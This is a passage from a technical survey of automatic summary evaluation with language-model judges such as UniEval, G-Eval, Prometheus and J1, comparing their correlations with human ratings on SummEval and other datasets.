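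No stage of UniEval's training used human scores for the quality of machine-written text, although people did label some of the intermediate data, for example by marking sentences as grammatical or not. *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) mistakenly groups UniEval and BARTScore with metrics that learn from human ratings of summaries. UniEval learned to tell intact references from damaged ones, and the faults of real systems are probably less obvious than damage such as a sentence taken from another news story. Its use as an evaluator depends on this skill carrying over to real systems' output.

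In the Kane example, UniEval gave the summary 0.04 for coherence (the experts gave 0.00), 0.41 for consistency (0.25), 0.92 for fluency (1.00) and 0.28 for relevance (0.33). Zhong and colleagues chose this example, so it doesn't show how well UniEval usually does. The question format also lets UniEval score new dimensions without new training. Zhong and colleagues scored chatbot replies for understandability just by changing the question.

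### G-Eval: a form to fill in

Liu and colleagues dropped the special training and gave written instructions to the general-purpose models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A G-Eval prompt for summaries opens with the task of rating one summary on one dimension. The wording resembles instructions for human raters and includes a request to keep the document open while reviewing. The prompt then defines the dimension and gives a scale. Under the definition of coherence, a summary should build from sentence to sentence and not be "a heap of related information".

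The next part is a list of evaluation steps, which the model writes itself. The user gives it the task and the definition, adds the heading "Evaluation Steps:" and lets it continue. For coherence, the model produced three steps:

1. Read the article and identify its main topic and key points.
2. Check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order.
3. Assign a score from 1 to 5.

The prompt for every summary then contains the same steps, followed by the article, the candidate summary and a form with a blank for the score. It does not include a reference summary.

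Liu and colleagues call the steps a chain of thought. The term usually means reasoning that a model writes before it answers a particular question, but here the model writes no reasoning about the individual summary because the form allows only a score. The steps also change the criterion slightly. The definition of coherence concerns how sentences fit together, but the second step also has the model check for key points, which SummEval counts under relevance.

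A plain rating has two drawbacks. Liu and colleagues found that one number, such as 3, often dominates, and that models usually answer in whole numbers even when the prompt requests decimals. Many summaries therefore tie. G-Eval's remedy is to use the probabilities of all the possible ratings instead of only the most probable one. With s₁ to sₙ for the ratings on the scale,

score = Σᵢ p(sᵢ) · sᵢ.

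Here are two summaries that would tie on the plain rating.

| Summary | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | Most probable rating | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3 | 3.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3 | 2.8 |

For A, the sum is 0.2 + 1.8 + 1.2. The most likely rating is 3 for both summaries, but the next most likely is 4 for A and 2 for B, and the weighted score preserves that difference. Weighting can also reverse a ranking. A summary with a probability of 0.5 on 4, 0.1 on 3 and 0.4 on 1 has a plain rating of 4 but a weighted score of 2.7, which is lower than the score of a summary that is certain to get a 3.

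Token probabilities were available for GPT-3.5 but not, at the time, for GPT-4. For GPT-4, Liu and colleagues instead sampled 20 ratings of each summary and averaged them. If two of the 20 ratings are 2, twelve are 3 and six are 4, the average is again 3.2. This average is only an estimate, with a typical sampling error of about 0.13 for summaries like A and B, so sampling will rarely reverse a gap of 0.4 between two summaries but will often reverse a gap of 0.1. Sampling also takes more work, since scoring SummEval's 1,600 summaries on four dimensions this way requires 128,000 ratings.

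Ties have remained a problem for judges that give a plain number. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 models rate pairs of chatbot answers in which GPT-4 preferred one answer. On a 1-to-5 scale, Llama 3 70B gave the preferred answer a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and the same score as the other answer in 42.5%. A 1-to-10 scale lowered the share of ties to 27.1%.

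Girrbach and colleagues also tried two alternatives to G-Eval's weighting. The first resembles UniEval without the training. The prompt asks whether the answer is good, and the score is the probability of "yes". These scores were mostly close to 0 or 1, so they separated good answers from bad ones but gave little information about how good or bad each answer was. The second is a probe, a simple formula trained to predict quality from the numbers inside the model just before it writes its rating. Probes require access to those numbers and training examples of known quality.

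### Pairwise comparison

People often find it easier to say which of two texts is better than to give each a score, and the same may be true of models. Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, tested this with open models of up to 13 billion parameters, most of which were poor at direct scoring. The prompt contains the article, two summaries labelled A and B, and a question such as which summary is more consistent. The probability that A is better is

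p = P("Summary A") / (P("Summary A") + P("Summary B")),

which is UniEval's formula with different words. If the model's owner doesn't release probabilities, the user can repeat the question and count how often A wins.

To rank many candidates, the program compares them in pairs and sorts them by the share of comparisons each wins. Comparing every pair in both orders takes N(N − 1) comparisons for N candidates. For SummEval's 16 summaries of an article, that is 240 comparisons per dimension, whereas direct scoring takes 16 ratings, or 320 with G-Eval's sampling.

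Both orders matter because many models favour whichever text comes first, or whichever comes second. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, ran each comparison twice with the order swapped and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. Otherwise they recorded a tie. Liusie and colleagues instead corrected the probability itself:

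corrected p = αp / (αp + 1 − p).

They chose α so that each position won half the time over all comparisons. For a model that favours the first position, α might be 0.5. A summary shown first with p = 0.6 then drops to 0.43 and loses. To win, it needs an uncorrected p of at least 0.67.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the number of comparisons. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) describes an earlier approach that averages a candidate's winning probabilities over a random sample of pairs. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Human Judgement*, used merge sort, which repeatedly combines two short ranked lists into a longer one and takes at most 49 comparisons to sort 16 candidates. But once A has beaten B and B has beaten C, merge sort never compares A with C, even though the model may well prefer C to A. A more careful version, called PairS, keeps several possible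 rankings open when the model is nearly undecided about a pair, and later picks the most probable one.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues turned to comparisons after failing to correct a model's direct scores. They had adjusted the model's ratings to fit the overall spread of human ratings, in case they were generally too high or too low. This cut the average error from 1.62 points to 1.16 on a set of stories, but raised it from 0.78 to 0.86 on SummEval's coherence ratings. They concluded that the model differed from people in its standards as well as in its use of the scale.

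Comparing candidates shows which is better but not whether any of them is good, since the best of 16 summaries can still be bad. Each new system must also be compared with the old ones, whereas a direct score can stand alone. However, Zheng and colleagues expected direct scores to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes.

### Marking errors and checking facts

A single rating doesn't show a developer what is wrong with a text. Translation experts often mark each error in a translation and label its type and severity, under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics. A common weighting subtracts one point for a minor error and five for a major one, so a translation with one major and two minor errors loses seven points. GEMBA-MQM, which Tom Kocmi and Christian Federmann published in 2023, uses GPT-4 to mark and label the errors. Its output is easier to check than a score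 alone, because a reader can judge whether each marked phrase is wrong.

Other evaluators check only factual consistency. FactCC, as Liu and colleagues describe it, is a BERT model that classifies a summary as consistent with the article or not. QAGS generates questions from the summary and checks whether the article gives the same answers. For example, if the summary says that the bank raised rates on Tuesday but the article says Monday, the question "When did the bank raise rates?" gets two different answers, which lowers the score. QuestEval and MQAG also use questions, and MQAG's are multiple-choice.

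A third method splits the text into short claims and reports the share that a trusted source supports, as in FActScore, a 2023 metric that Sewon Min and colleagues developed for biographies. The Tuesday summary contains two claims, that the bank raised rates and that it did so on Tuesday. Only the first is true, so the score is 0.5. All these methods can miss an error if an intermediate step fails, for example because no question covers the error or the program splits a claim badly. They also don't measure coherence or fluency.

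### Prometheus and other fine-tuned judges

Researchers who use a commercial model as a judge can't control when its owner changes it, and in 2023 using one was expensive. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Prometheus* that having GPT-4 grade 1,000 answers from each of 16 models could cost over $2,000. They fine-tuned an open model, the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat, to do the grading instead.

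Prometheus takes as input the instruction given to a chatbot, the chatbot's answer, a reference answer that would deserve full marks, and a rubric that defines one criterion and describes what each score from 1 to 5 means. Unlike G-Eval, it writes a paragraph of feedback on that particular answer before giving a score.

GPT-4 wrote nearly all the training data. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics by hand, and GPT-4 expanded these to 1,000 and wrote 20 instructions for each. For every instruction, it then wrote five answers, one for each score from 1 to 5, with matching feedback. This produced 100,000 examples, with each score equally common so that the judge would not learn to favour one. Each answer is labelled with the score it was written to deserve, so the labels, like UniEval's, come from how the texts were made and not from human ratings.

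The original Prometheus only gave scores. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, added comparisons. They took the five answers to each instruction and formed all ten possible pairs, which gave 200,000 training examples in which the answer with the higher score is the winner. GPT-4 wrote new feedback on how the two answers differed. Training one model on both tasks worked less well than training two models and then merging them. In the simplest form of merging, every parameter of the final model is a weighted average of the corresponding parameters:

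θ = α · θ(scoring) + (1 − α) · θ(comparison).

They tried several ways of merging and chose a variant of this one. The result can do either task, depending on the prompt.

Fine-tuning can make a judge less flexible, though. Prometheus 2 didn't follow the instruction when Girrbach and colleagues asked it for only a rating, or only a yes or no, so they could not use its probabilities as they did with general models. These judges were also trained mainly on chatbot answers, and good results there may not hold for news summaries.

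### Reasoning judges

Since 2025, researchers have also trained judges to think at length before giving a verdict. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the successful ones more likely. Success has to be easy to check, so they needed pairs of answers with a known winner, and they built 22,000 without human raters. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer had a wrong result. For 17,000 requests from real chatbot users, a model altered the request and answered the altered version, which should make the answer a poor reply to the original. The method resembles UniEval's damaged summaries and has the same weakness, since some of the supposedly worse answers may be good.

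During training, the judge writes its reasoning and then names the better answer, receiving a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. To reduce the effect of answer order, Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a stricter reward, which the judge receives only if it picks the right answer in both orders. The training method samples several judgments of the same pair and favours those with rewards above the group's average. Although nobody specifies what good reasoning looks like, the trained judges learned to list criteria, write their own reference answer and recheck their conclusions.

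A second version of J1 scores a single answer from 0 to 10. It trains on the same pairs but scores the two answers separately, and it is rewarded if the better one gets the higher score. This avoids position effects and lets a judge learn to give scores without training on correct scores.

*JudgeLRM* (2025) describes a similar judge that reasons first and then scores two answers from 1 to 10. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a judge to write and run code while it reasons. Code could settle questions that models often get wrong by reading alone, such as whether a summary keeps to a word limit.

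Long reasoning makes each judgment slower and more expensive, and it probably makes G-Eval's weighting less useful. Once a model has written several sentences explaining why a summary deserves a 3, it is likely to put nearly all its probability on "3". Recovering the earlier uncertainty would require sampling the full reasoning several times.

### Rubrics made of separate checks

Many recent judges use a rubric of a different kind from Prometheus's. Instead of describing five levels of one quality, it lists specific things that a good answer to one particular task should contain or avoid. For a summary of the interest-rate story, a rubric might require that the summary say that the bank raised rates, give the size of the rise and name the day. The judge decides whether the text meets each item, and a program adds up the results. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which applies the method to Brazilian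 university entrance exams, the score is

S = 10 · m / k,

where k is the number of items and m the number that the answer meets. A summary that gives the rise and its size but the wrong day would meet two of the three items and score 6.67.

Some rubrics also include faults, such as "states a figure that is not in the article", which subtract points. These can confuse a judge, because answering "yes, it meets this item" lowers the score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore prompts the judge to decide only whether the text fits the description, and leaves whether that is good or bad to the scoring. The judge handles one item per call and writes a short critique before each verdict.

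People can write the rubrics, but a model often does. In one method that *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses as a baseline, the model works only from the user's request. It sketches what a strong answer would cover, lists likely failures and writes four to seven questions. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) prompts for items that are hard to satisfy with padding or keywords and that don't overlap, because a text could otherwise lose several points for a single fault. In *AutoMetrics* (2025), a model reads examples of good and bad texts, then writes descriptions of the levels from 1 to 5.

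A rubric's main advantage is that people can inspect it. *Open Rubric System* (2026) points out that other judges usually keep their standards inside the model, where users can neither read nor edit them. With a rubric, a user who disagrees with a score can see which item caused it and change that item. The disadvantage is that the score can only reflect what is on the list, so a summary would lose no points for an invented quotation if no item covered quotations. The judge's prompt in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) forbids it to consider anything beyond the rubric, including outside knowledge.

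Using a model to write the rubric can also bring that model's preferences into the test. *BLUEX v2* acknowledges a possible circularity because Sabiá-4 wrote the rubrics, graded the answers and was one of the 21 models tested. *GIM* (2026) reduces dependence on any one judge by having five models grade every answer.

Separate checks also take a lot of computation. *Autorubric* (2026), a software package for such judges, makes one call for each combination of judge and item, so five judges and six items require 30 calls for a single text. Rubrics with level descriptions add computation because the judge has to reread all the descriptions for every text. *RubriX* (2026) tries to avoid this extra computation with a trained model that scores the options directly and writes nothing.

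The table lists each design's input and output, and what a user needs to run or build it. For judges of chatbot answers, "source" means the user's request.

| Design | Source | Reference | Criteria | Output | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | In one version | In the other versions | None | Average log-probability | A model with accessible token probabilities |
| GPTScore | Usually | Sometimes | Short definition in the prompt | Log-probability for each dimension | A model with accessible token probabilities |
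| UniEval | For coherence and consistency | For relevance | One question per dimension | Score from 0 to 1 for each dimension | Training on damaged references and related tasks |
| G-Eval | Yes | No | Definition and model-written steps | Weighted rating, usually from 1 to 5 | A strong general model, with probabilities or repeated samples |
| Pairwise comparison | Yes | Optional | A question or definition | A winner, or a ranking | Many comparisons, preferably in both orders |
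| Error marking | Yes | Optional | Error types and severities | A list of errors and a total penalty | A strong general model or training on marked errors |
| Fact checking | Yes | No | Factual support only | A verdict or the share of facts supported | A trained classifier, or models that write questions or split claims |
| Prometheus | Yes | Usually | Rubric describing each score | Feedback and a score from 1 to 5 | Training on 100,000 examples written by GPT-4 |
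| J1 | Yes | No, but it may write its own | General instructions | Reasoning, then a winner or a score | Reinforcement learning on 22,000 pairs |
| Rubric of separate checks | Yes | Sometimes, when writing the rubric | A list of items for each task | The share of items met, sometimes weighted | A rubric for every task and often one call per item |

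## Correlation studies on summarisation

Two papers provide the central comparison between overlap metrics and language-model evaluators, both using the SummEval ratings. In 2022, Zhong and colleagues correlated ROUGE, BERTScore, MoverScore, BARTScore and UniEval with the experts' scores. A year later, Liu and colleagues repeated those figures and added results for GPTScore and G-Eval.

### SummEval in 2022 and 2023

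The table gives summary-level Spearman coefficients, so it shows how well each method ranks summaries of the same article.

| Method | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.167 | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.326 | 0.192 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.184 | 0.187 | 0.159 | 0.290 | 0.205 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.128 | 0.115 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.165 |
| MoverScore | 0.159 | 0.157 | 0.129 | 0.318 | 0.191 |
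| BERTScore | 0.284 | 0.110 | 0.193 | 0.312 | 0.225 |
| BARTScore | 0.448 | 0.382 | 0.356 | 0.356 | 0.385 |
| GPTScore | 0.434 | 0.449 | 0.403 | 0.381 | 0.417 |
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 |
| G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.401 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.547 | 0.514 |

The averages printed for G-Eval differ slightly from the means of its four columns, which are 0.409 for GPT-3.5 and 0.523 for GPT-4, but the order is the same with either set of averages.

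G-Eval with GPT-4 has an average correlation with expert ratings (Kendall's τ) of 0.418, compared with 0.377 for UniEval and 0.161 for ROUGE-2, the best ROUGE variant. If ties are ignored, G-Eval would prefer the same summary as the experts in about 71% of pairs from the same article, compared with 69% for UniEval and 58% for ROUGE-2.

Embeddings alone improved correlation with human ratings only slightly. BERTScore beats ROUGE mainly on coherence, and its correlation of 0.110 for consistency is the lowest in that column. This is expected, because it gives similar vectors to words like "Monday" and "Tuesday" and so can miss a swap between them. Correlations rise sharply with BARTScore, the first method in the table to use the source article.

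UniEval correlated better with human ratings than G-Eval with GPT-3.5 on all four dimensions, although it is a much smaller model. It may have benefited from training on CNN/DailyMail summaries, the same kind it was tested on. G-Eval with GPT-4 scored higher than UniEval, but by less than 0.01 on coherence and fluency. Almost all of its lead is in relevance and consistency. Neither paper's table includes confidence intervals, and with 100 articles a difference of 0.01 is too small to be meaningful.

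ROUGE comes closest to the language models on relevance. G-Eval with GPT-4 leads the best ROUGE variant by 0.40 on coherence but by 0.22 on relevance, where G-Eval with GPT-3.5 leads by only 0.06. This is probably because a reference records what one person thought important in the article. Sharing words with it is some evidence that a summary has the right content, but hardly any evidence that its sentences follow from one another. BARTScore and UniEval also use the reference for relevance. Zhong and colleagues gave their evaluator only the first of SummEval's 11 references, and if they treated ROUGE the same way, more references might have raised ROUGE's figures somewhat. G-Eval with GPT-4 reached 0.547 on relevance without a reference, so a strong model can apparently judge importance quite well from the article.

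Shen and colleagues ran a separate test with different prompts in *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*. They pooled 1,200 summaries from the 12 abstractive systems in SummEval and had ChatGPT and GPT-4 write one sentence of reasoning and then a score for each. Averaged over the four dimensions, Spearman's coefficient was 0.48 for GPT-4, 0.39 for ChatGPT, 0.28 for BERTScore and 0.19 for ROUGE-1. Two versions of BARTScore fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail reached 0.40 and 0.41, so a small model trained on the relevant material again did at least as well as a general model of the GPT-3.5 generation.

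### QAGS and Topical-Chat

The name QAGS refers to both a question-based metric and a collection of human judgments, which its creators gathered to test whether metrics can detect factual errors in summaries. One part of the collection covers CNN/DailyMail summaries, which mostly copy from the article. The other covers XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries in largely new words. XSum's makers used each article's first sentence as its summary and deleted it from the article, as Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) explain in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*. A system trained on such pairs can easily learn to state things the article does not contain.

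These are Spearman correlations with the human judgments of consistency. The UniEval figures come from a version trained on consistency alone.

| Method | CNN/DailyMail part | XSum part | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.418 | 0.083 | 0.250 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.324 | −0.011 | 0.156 |
| BERTScore | 0.505 | 0.008 | 0.256 |
| FactCC | 0.484 | 0.259 | 0.371 |
| BARTScore | 0.680 | 0.159 | 0.420 |
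| UniEval | 0.662 | 0.488 | 0.575 |
| G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.516 | 0.406 | 0.461 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.685 | 0.537 | 0.611 |

On the XSum part, ROUGE-L and BERTScore give no information about whether a summary is accurate. Their respectable correlations on the other part probably come from copying. When references consist largely of sentences from the article, a summary that copies from the article tends to share words with the reference and also to be accurate. Overlap and accuracy therefore rise together, but this link disappears once systems use their own words.

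BARTScore's fall from 0.680 to 0.159 is more surprising, because BARTScore does use the article. It probably falls because it penalises unusual wording, which is common in freely worded summaries. UniEval and G-Eval with GPT-4 lose much less. On the CNN/DailyMail part, the ranking of the metrics depends on the correlation coefficient used. With Pearson's r, BARTScore leads at 0.735, followed by UniEval at 0.682 and G-Eval with GPT-4 at 0.631.

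Both papers also used Topical-Chat, a set of chatbot replies that people rated for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and use of a given fact. Average Spearman correlations were 0.244 for ROUGE-L, 0.273 for BERTScore and 0.331 for METEOR, compared with 0.585 for G-Eval with GPT-3.5 and 0.588 with GPT-4. Zhong and colleagues reported 0.577 for UniEval, close to G-Eval's scores, but Liu and colleagues list it at 0.417, which makes G-Eval look far better. The lower figure may be a Kendall coefficient printed in a Spearman column. In each of UniEval's four pairs of figures in Liu and colleagues' table, the second is roughly three quarters of the first, a common ratio between Kendall's and Spearman's coefficients for the same data.

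### Newer judges on the same summaries

GPT-3.5 and the first GPT-4 are long out of date, and researchers have since tried many other models on SummEval. Narayanan used six sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, to rate all 1,600 summaries, weighting the possible scores as G-Eval does. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (*SLMJury*, 2026) tested 16 open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (*LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, 2024) included SummEval among 20 datasets and gave their models instructions similar to the original raters'. The table shows some of their results, averaged over the four dimensions.

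| Judge | Study | Coefficient | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32B | Narayanan | Pearson | 0.55 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Bavaresco and colleagues | Spearman | 0.54 |
| Phi-4, 14B | Laddha and colleagues | Spearman | 0.52 |
| Qwen3, 14B | Laddha and colleagues | Spearman | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | Bavaresco and colleagues | Spearman | 0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Bavaresco and colleagues | Spearman | 0.38 |
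| GPT-4o | Bavaresco and colleagues | Spearman | 0.35 |

These figures are not strictly comparable with those of 2022 and 2023, because Narayanan and Laddha and colleagues correlated scores over all 1,600 summaries at once instead of within each article. The best results are still close to 0.5, roughly where GPT-4 was in 2023, but Phi-4 can now reach that level and is small enough to run on a single graphics card. None of the three studies tried the largest models of 2026 on SummEval, and those may do better. A higher score would need careful interpretation, because the ratings have been public since 2020 and newer models may have seen them in training. Bavaresco and colleagues list such leakage among the risks of using existing datasets.

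GPT-4o's correlation of 0.35 is lower than UniEval's, which is odd for a much stronger model. The set-up probably explains this. Bavaresco and colleagues asked for a rating without an explanation, and the resulting scores could contain many ties. How a model is asked seems to matter about as much as which model is used, at least above a certain size.

Size does matter among smaller models. Narayanan's smallest model, with half a billion parameters, averaged 0.13, and the one with 7 billion reached 0.48, though the 3-billion model did worse than a model half its size. More reasoning didn't help on this task either. In tests by Laddha and colleagues, two versions of Phi-4 that reason at length before answering scored 0.48 and 0.49, slightly below the plain version.

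Part of the remaining gap may come from the human ratings. A single expert's scores correlate with the mean of the other two at 0.76 on average, but at only 0.595 for relevance, where Narayanan's largest model reaches 0.594. The model's scores correlate with the experts' ratings, but their correlation with the crowd workers' ratings is close to zero.

The newer judges are weakest on fluency. The best models in *SLMJury* had correlations of 0.53 to 0.62 on coherence but 0.36 to 0.42 on fluency. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, found worse results on fluency when they measured agreement instead of correlation. They compared SummEval scores from the 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 with the median expert rating on 320 summaries. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.48 and 0.64 on coherence, consistency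 and relevance, but on fluency it was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen.

Haldar and colleagues suspect that their prompt contributed to this. It asked for text without formatting problems, and SummEval's summaries are all in lower case. A judge that follows the prompt literally will mark down nearly every summary, including the many that the experts gave a 5. That can greatly lower alpha while hardly affecting a correlation. The shift in scores matters to a user who wants, for example, to reject summaries that score below 4.

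Results on newer summaries are harder to find. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) introduces MSumBench, a benchmark of summaries written by language models, and compares several evaluators on faithfulness in six domains. The evaluators include G-Eval, a question-based metric, two trained fact-checking models and FineSurE, which prompts a model to check a summary sentence by sentence. G-Eval and FineSurE gave different results even though both ran on GPT-4o. FineSurE had the steadiest results across domains and did best in four of the six (reports, bookings, meetings and interviews).

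### Summaries by stronger systems

SummEval's systems are old, and many of their errors are easy to spot, such as repeating a word three times in a row. Current systems rarely make errors like this, so an evaluator has to detect subtler differences between their summaries.

Goyal and colleagues were among the first to find that the metrics failed on better summaries. They compared GPT-3, prompted only to summarise an article in a given number of sentences, with BRIO and T0, two systems trained on standard summarisation datasets. They used 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from spring 2022 to rule out any that GPT-3 might have seen in training. Three people per article read all three summaries and picked the best and the worst. They were given no definition of quality and could choose ties.

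By majority vote, raters chose GPT-3's summary as the best for 58% of the CNN articles, compared with 36% for BRIO and 8% for T0. On the BBC articles, the figures were 57% for GPT-3, 30% for T0 and 20% for BRIO. The raters unanimously chose GPT-3 on fewer than 30% of articles.

Goyal and colleagues then ran the metrics on 500 articles from each of the standard test sets. BRIO beat GPT-3 by 6.7 points of ROUGE-L on CNN, 11.1 on DailyMail and 20.4 on XSum. Researchers had considered a lead of about five ROUGE points large enough to trust. On XSum, whose articles come from the BBC, both ROUGE-L and BERTScore ranked BRIO, T0 and GPT-3 in the opposite order to the human raters. T0 also scored higher than GPT-3 on every dataset except Newsroom, the only one of the four that was not in T0's training data. The metrics evidently gave higher scores to summaries that imitated each dataset's references.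 The human and automatic comparisons used different articles, but that can hardly explain a complete reversal.

Goyal and colleagues tried seven metrics that need no reference, two for overall quality and five for factual accuracy, and none matched people's ranking of the systems on both XSum and CNN articles. The two quality metrics, SUPERT and BLANC, matched it on XSum but narrowly preferred BRIO on CNN. Both results are consistent with a preference for copying, because GPT-3 copied more than BRIO on XSum and less on CNN. The factuality metrics mostly gave GPT-3 low scores, although Goyal and colleagues rarely found factual errors when they read its summaries. Some of these metrics had learned from references as examples of good text, and developers had tested others only on the older kind of system.

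The study came before G-Eval and did not include UniEval, so it is evidence against the metrics of 2022 but not directly against prompted judges. UniEval might have the same weakness, since it was also trained on CNN/DailyMail references.

Prompted judges also have difficulty with close comparisons. Shen and colleagues counted how often each method agreed with the experts on which system was better, across all 66 pairs of their 12 systems. They then did the same for the 11 pairs with the closest average human scores. The table shows the number of correct choices, averaged over the four dimensions.

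| Method | All 66 pairs | 11 closest pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 44.75 | 3.75 |
| BERTScore | 45.5 | 4.75 |
| BARTScore, fine-tuned | 51.5 | 7.0 |
| ChatGPT | 58.5 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4 | 56.0 | 6.75 |

ChatGPT was right on 89% of all pairs but only 64% of the close ones (7 of 11). Shen and colleagues put chance at one in three because a tie is also possible. But real ties are probably rare for averages over 100 summaries, and if so, a coin toss would get 5.5 of the 11 right, which is not much worse than ChatGPT's 7. Having ChatGPT compare the two summaries directly didn't help, as it got an average of 6.5 right.

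They also tested whether agreement falls as summaries improve. For each system, they correlated the judge's scores with the experts' over its 100 summaries, and then correlated those 12 figures with the systems' average human scores. A value near zero would mean the judge works equally well on good and bad systems. For ChatGPT, Kendall's τ was −0.64 on consistency and −0.61 on fluency, and for GPT-4 it was −0.85 on relevance. The fine-tuned versions of BARTScore showed the same tendency. ROUGE showed no significant decline, but its correlation with the experts' scores was already low.

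Some of this decline comes from how correlation is calculated. If nearly all of a system's summaries deserve a 5 for consistency, the human scores hardly vary, and no judge's scores can correlate well with them. The strongest systems in SummEval average above 4.7 on that dimension. A lower coefficient therefore doesn't prove that the judge is worse at evaluating good summaries, but whatever the cause, it makes the judge less useful to a developer comparing two good systems. *References Matter* cites studies from 2019 and 2021 that also found lower correlations on high-quality text, so the problem is older than prompted judges.

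People also disagree more about good summaries. Liu and colleagues describe a set of comparisons between summaries by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5. The human raters' alpha on these was 0.07, barely above chance. When raters agree so little, a low correlation between their scores and the judge's is nearly impossible to interpret.

The kind of quality difference an evaluator must detect has also changed. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports human ratings of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, against human-written references. The human summaries led by 0.17 to 0.51 points out of 5 on informativeness and faithfulness, but trailed GPT and Claude by 0.13 to 0.25 on coherence. In SummEval, by contrast, the systems' average coherence scores span almost two points. An evaluator that correlated with human ratings because it detected incoherent text in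 2019 output may be of little use for finding a missing fact in a polished 2026 summary. It might also prefer the smoother text, which would now often be the less faithful one.

### Twenty datasets at once

A judge's result on SummEval is a poor predictor of its results on other datasets. Bavaresco and colleagues built JUDGE-BENCH from 20 existing datasets with more than 70,000 rated items and tested 11 models on them. They used Spearman's coefficient for numerical ratings and Cohen's kappa for categories such as "safe" and "unsafe". Like alpha, kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Where a dataset included several ratings of each item, they also estimated how well a single person agrees with the group.

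The table gives some of the results for GPT-4o and for the best of the six models that nearly always gave a valid answer.

| Dataset | Measure | GPT-4o | Best of six | Single person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (LLMBar) | kappa | 0.84 | 0.84 | – |
| Generated recipes | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | kappa | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | Spearman | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
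| News summaries (SummEval) | Spearman | 0.35 | 0.54 | – |
| Chatbot replies (Topical-Chat) | Spearman | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Safety of conversations (DICES-990) | kappa | −0.24 | −0.09 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o's agreement with human judgments averaged 0.50 (standard deviation 0.21) on the numerical datasets and 0.28 (standard deviation 0.32) on the categorical ones. It agreed with the group better than a typical person did on recipes, but worse than chance on safety. Some of the poor safety results come from refusals, because Bavaresco and colleagues replaced invalid answers with random ones.

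Even within news summarisation, GPT-4o scored 0.59 on one dataset and 0.35 on the other. Its 0.26 on Topical-Chat is less than half of what Liu and colleagues reported for G-Eval with either model. The two results don't contradict each other, because the prompts and scoring differed, but they show that a score from one set-up may not hold in another. Bavaresco and colleagues also tried simple changes to the prompt, using worked examples, paraphrases and written reasoning, but none of them improved the results consistently.

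All the models' ratings matched human ratings more closely on human-written text than on machine-written text, which is what these judges are mainly used to score. The two groups of datasets involve different tasks, so the origin of the text may not be the cause of the gap. Bavaresco and colleagues recommend checking a judge against human ratings of the particular task before relying on it.

### Why an evaluator agrees

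A correlation doesn't show what an evaluator is responding to. Narayanan calculated that differences between the 16 systems in SummEval account for 30% of the variation in the experts' ratings for coherence, 34% for consistency, 24% for fluency and 18% for relevance. A program that gave each summary its system's average expert score, without reading the summary, would have a Pearson correlation with the experts equal to the square root of that share on each measure.

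| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that knows only the system | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

The language model does barely better than this program on coherence and consistency, and worse on fluency. Relevance is the only measure on which it is so far ahead that it must be responding to something beyond the general quality of the system. Qwen wasn't told which system wrote each summary, so it presumably does respond to the text. But systems' summaries have recognisable features, such as copied sentences or a certain length, and an evaluator that detected a few of them could reach 0.5 without judging any individual summary well. Which system wrote the summary accounts for 40% of the variation in Qwen's scores, compared with 27% for the experts. The 40% falls only to 37%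 when Narayanan corrects for length, so length is not the main explanation.

Language-model evaluators and people can also agree because they make the same mistakes. If both give higher marks to confident prose, their scores will rise together whether or not the confident summaries are better. Bavaresco and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method.

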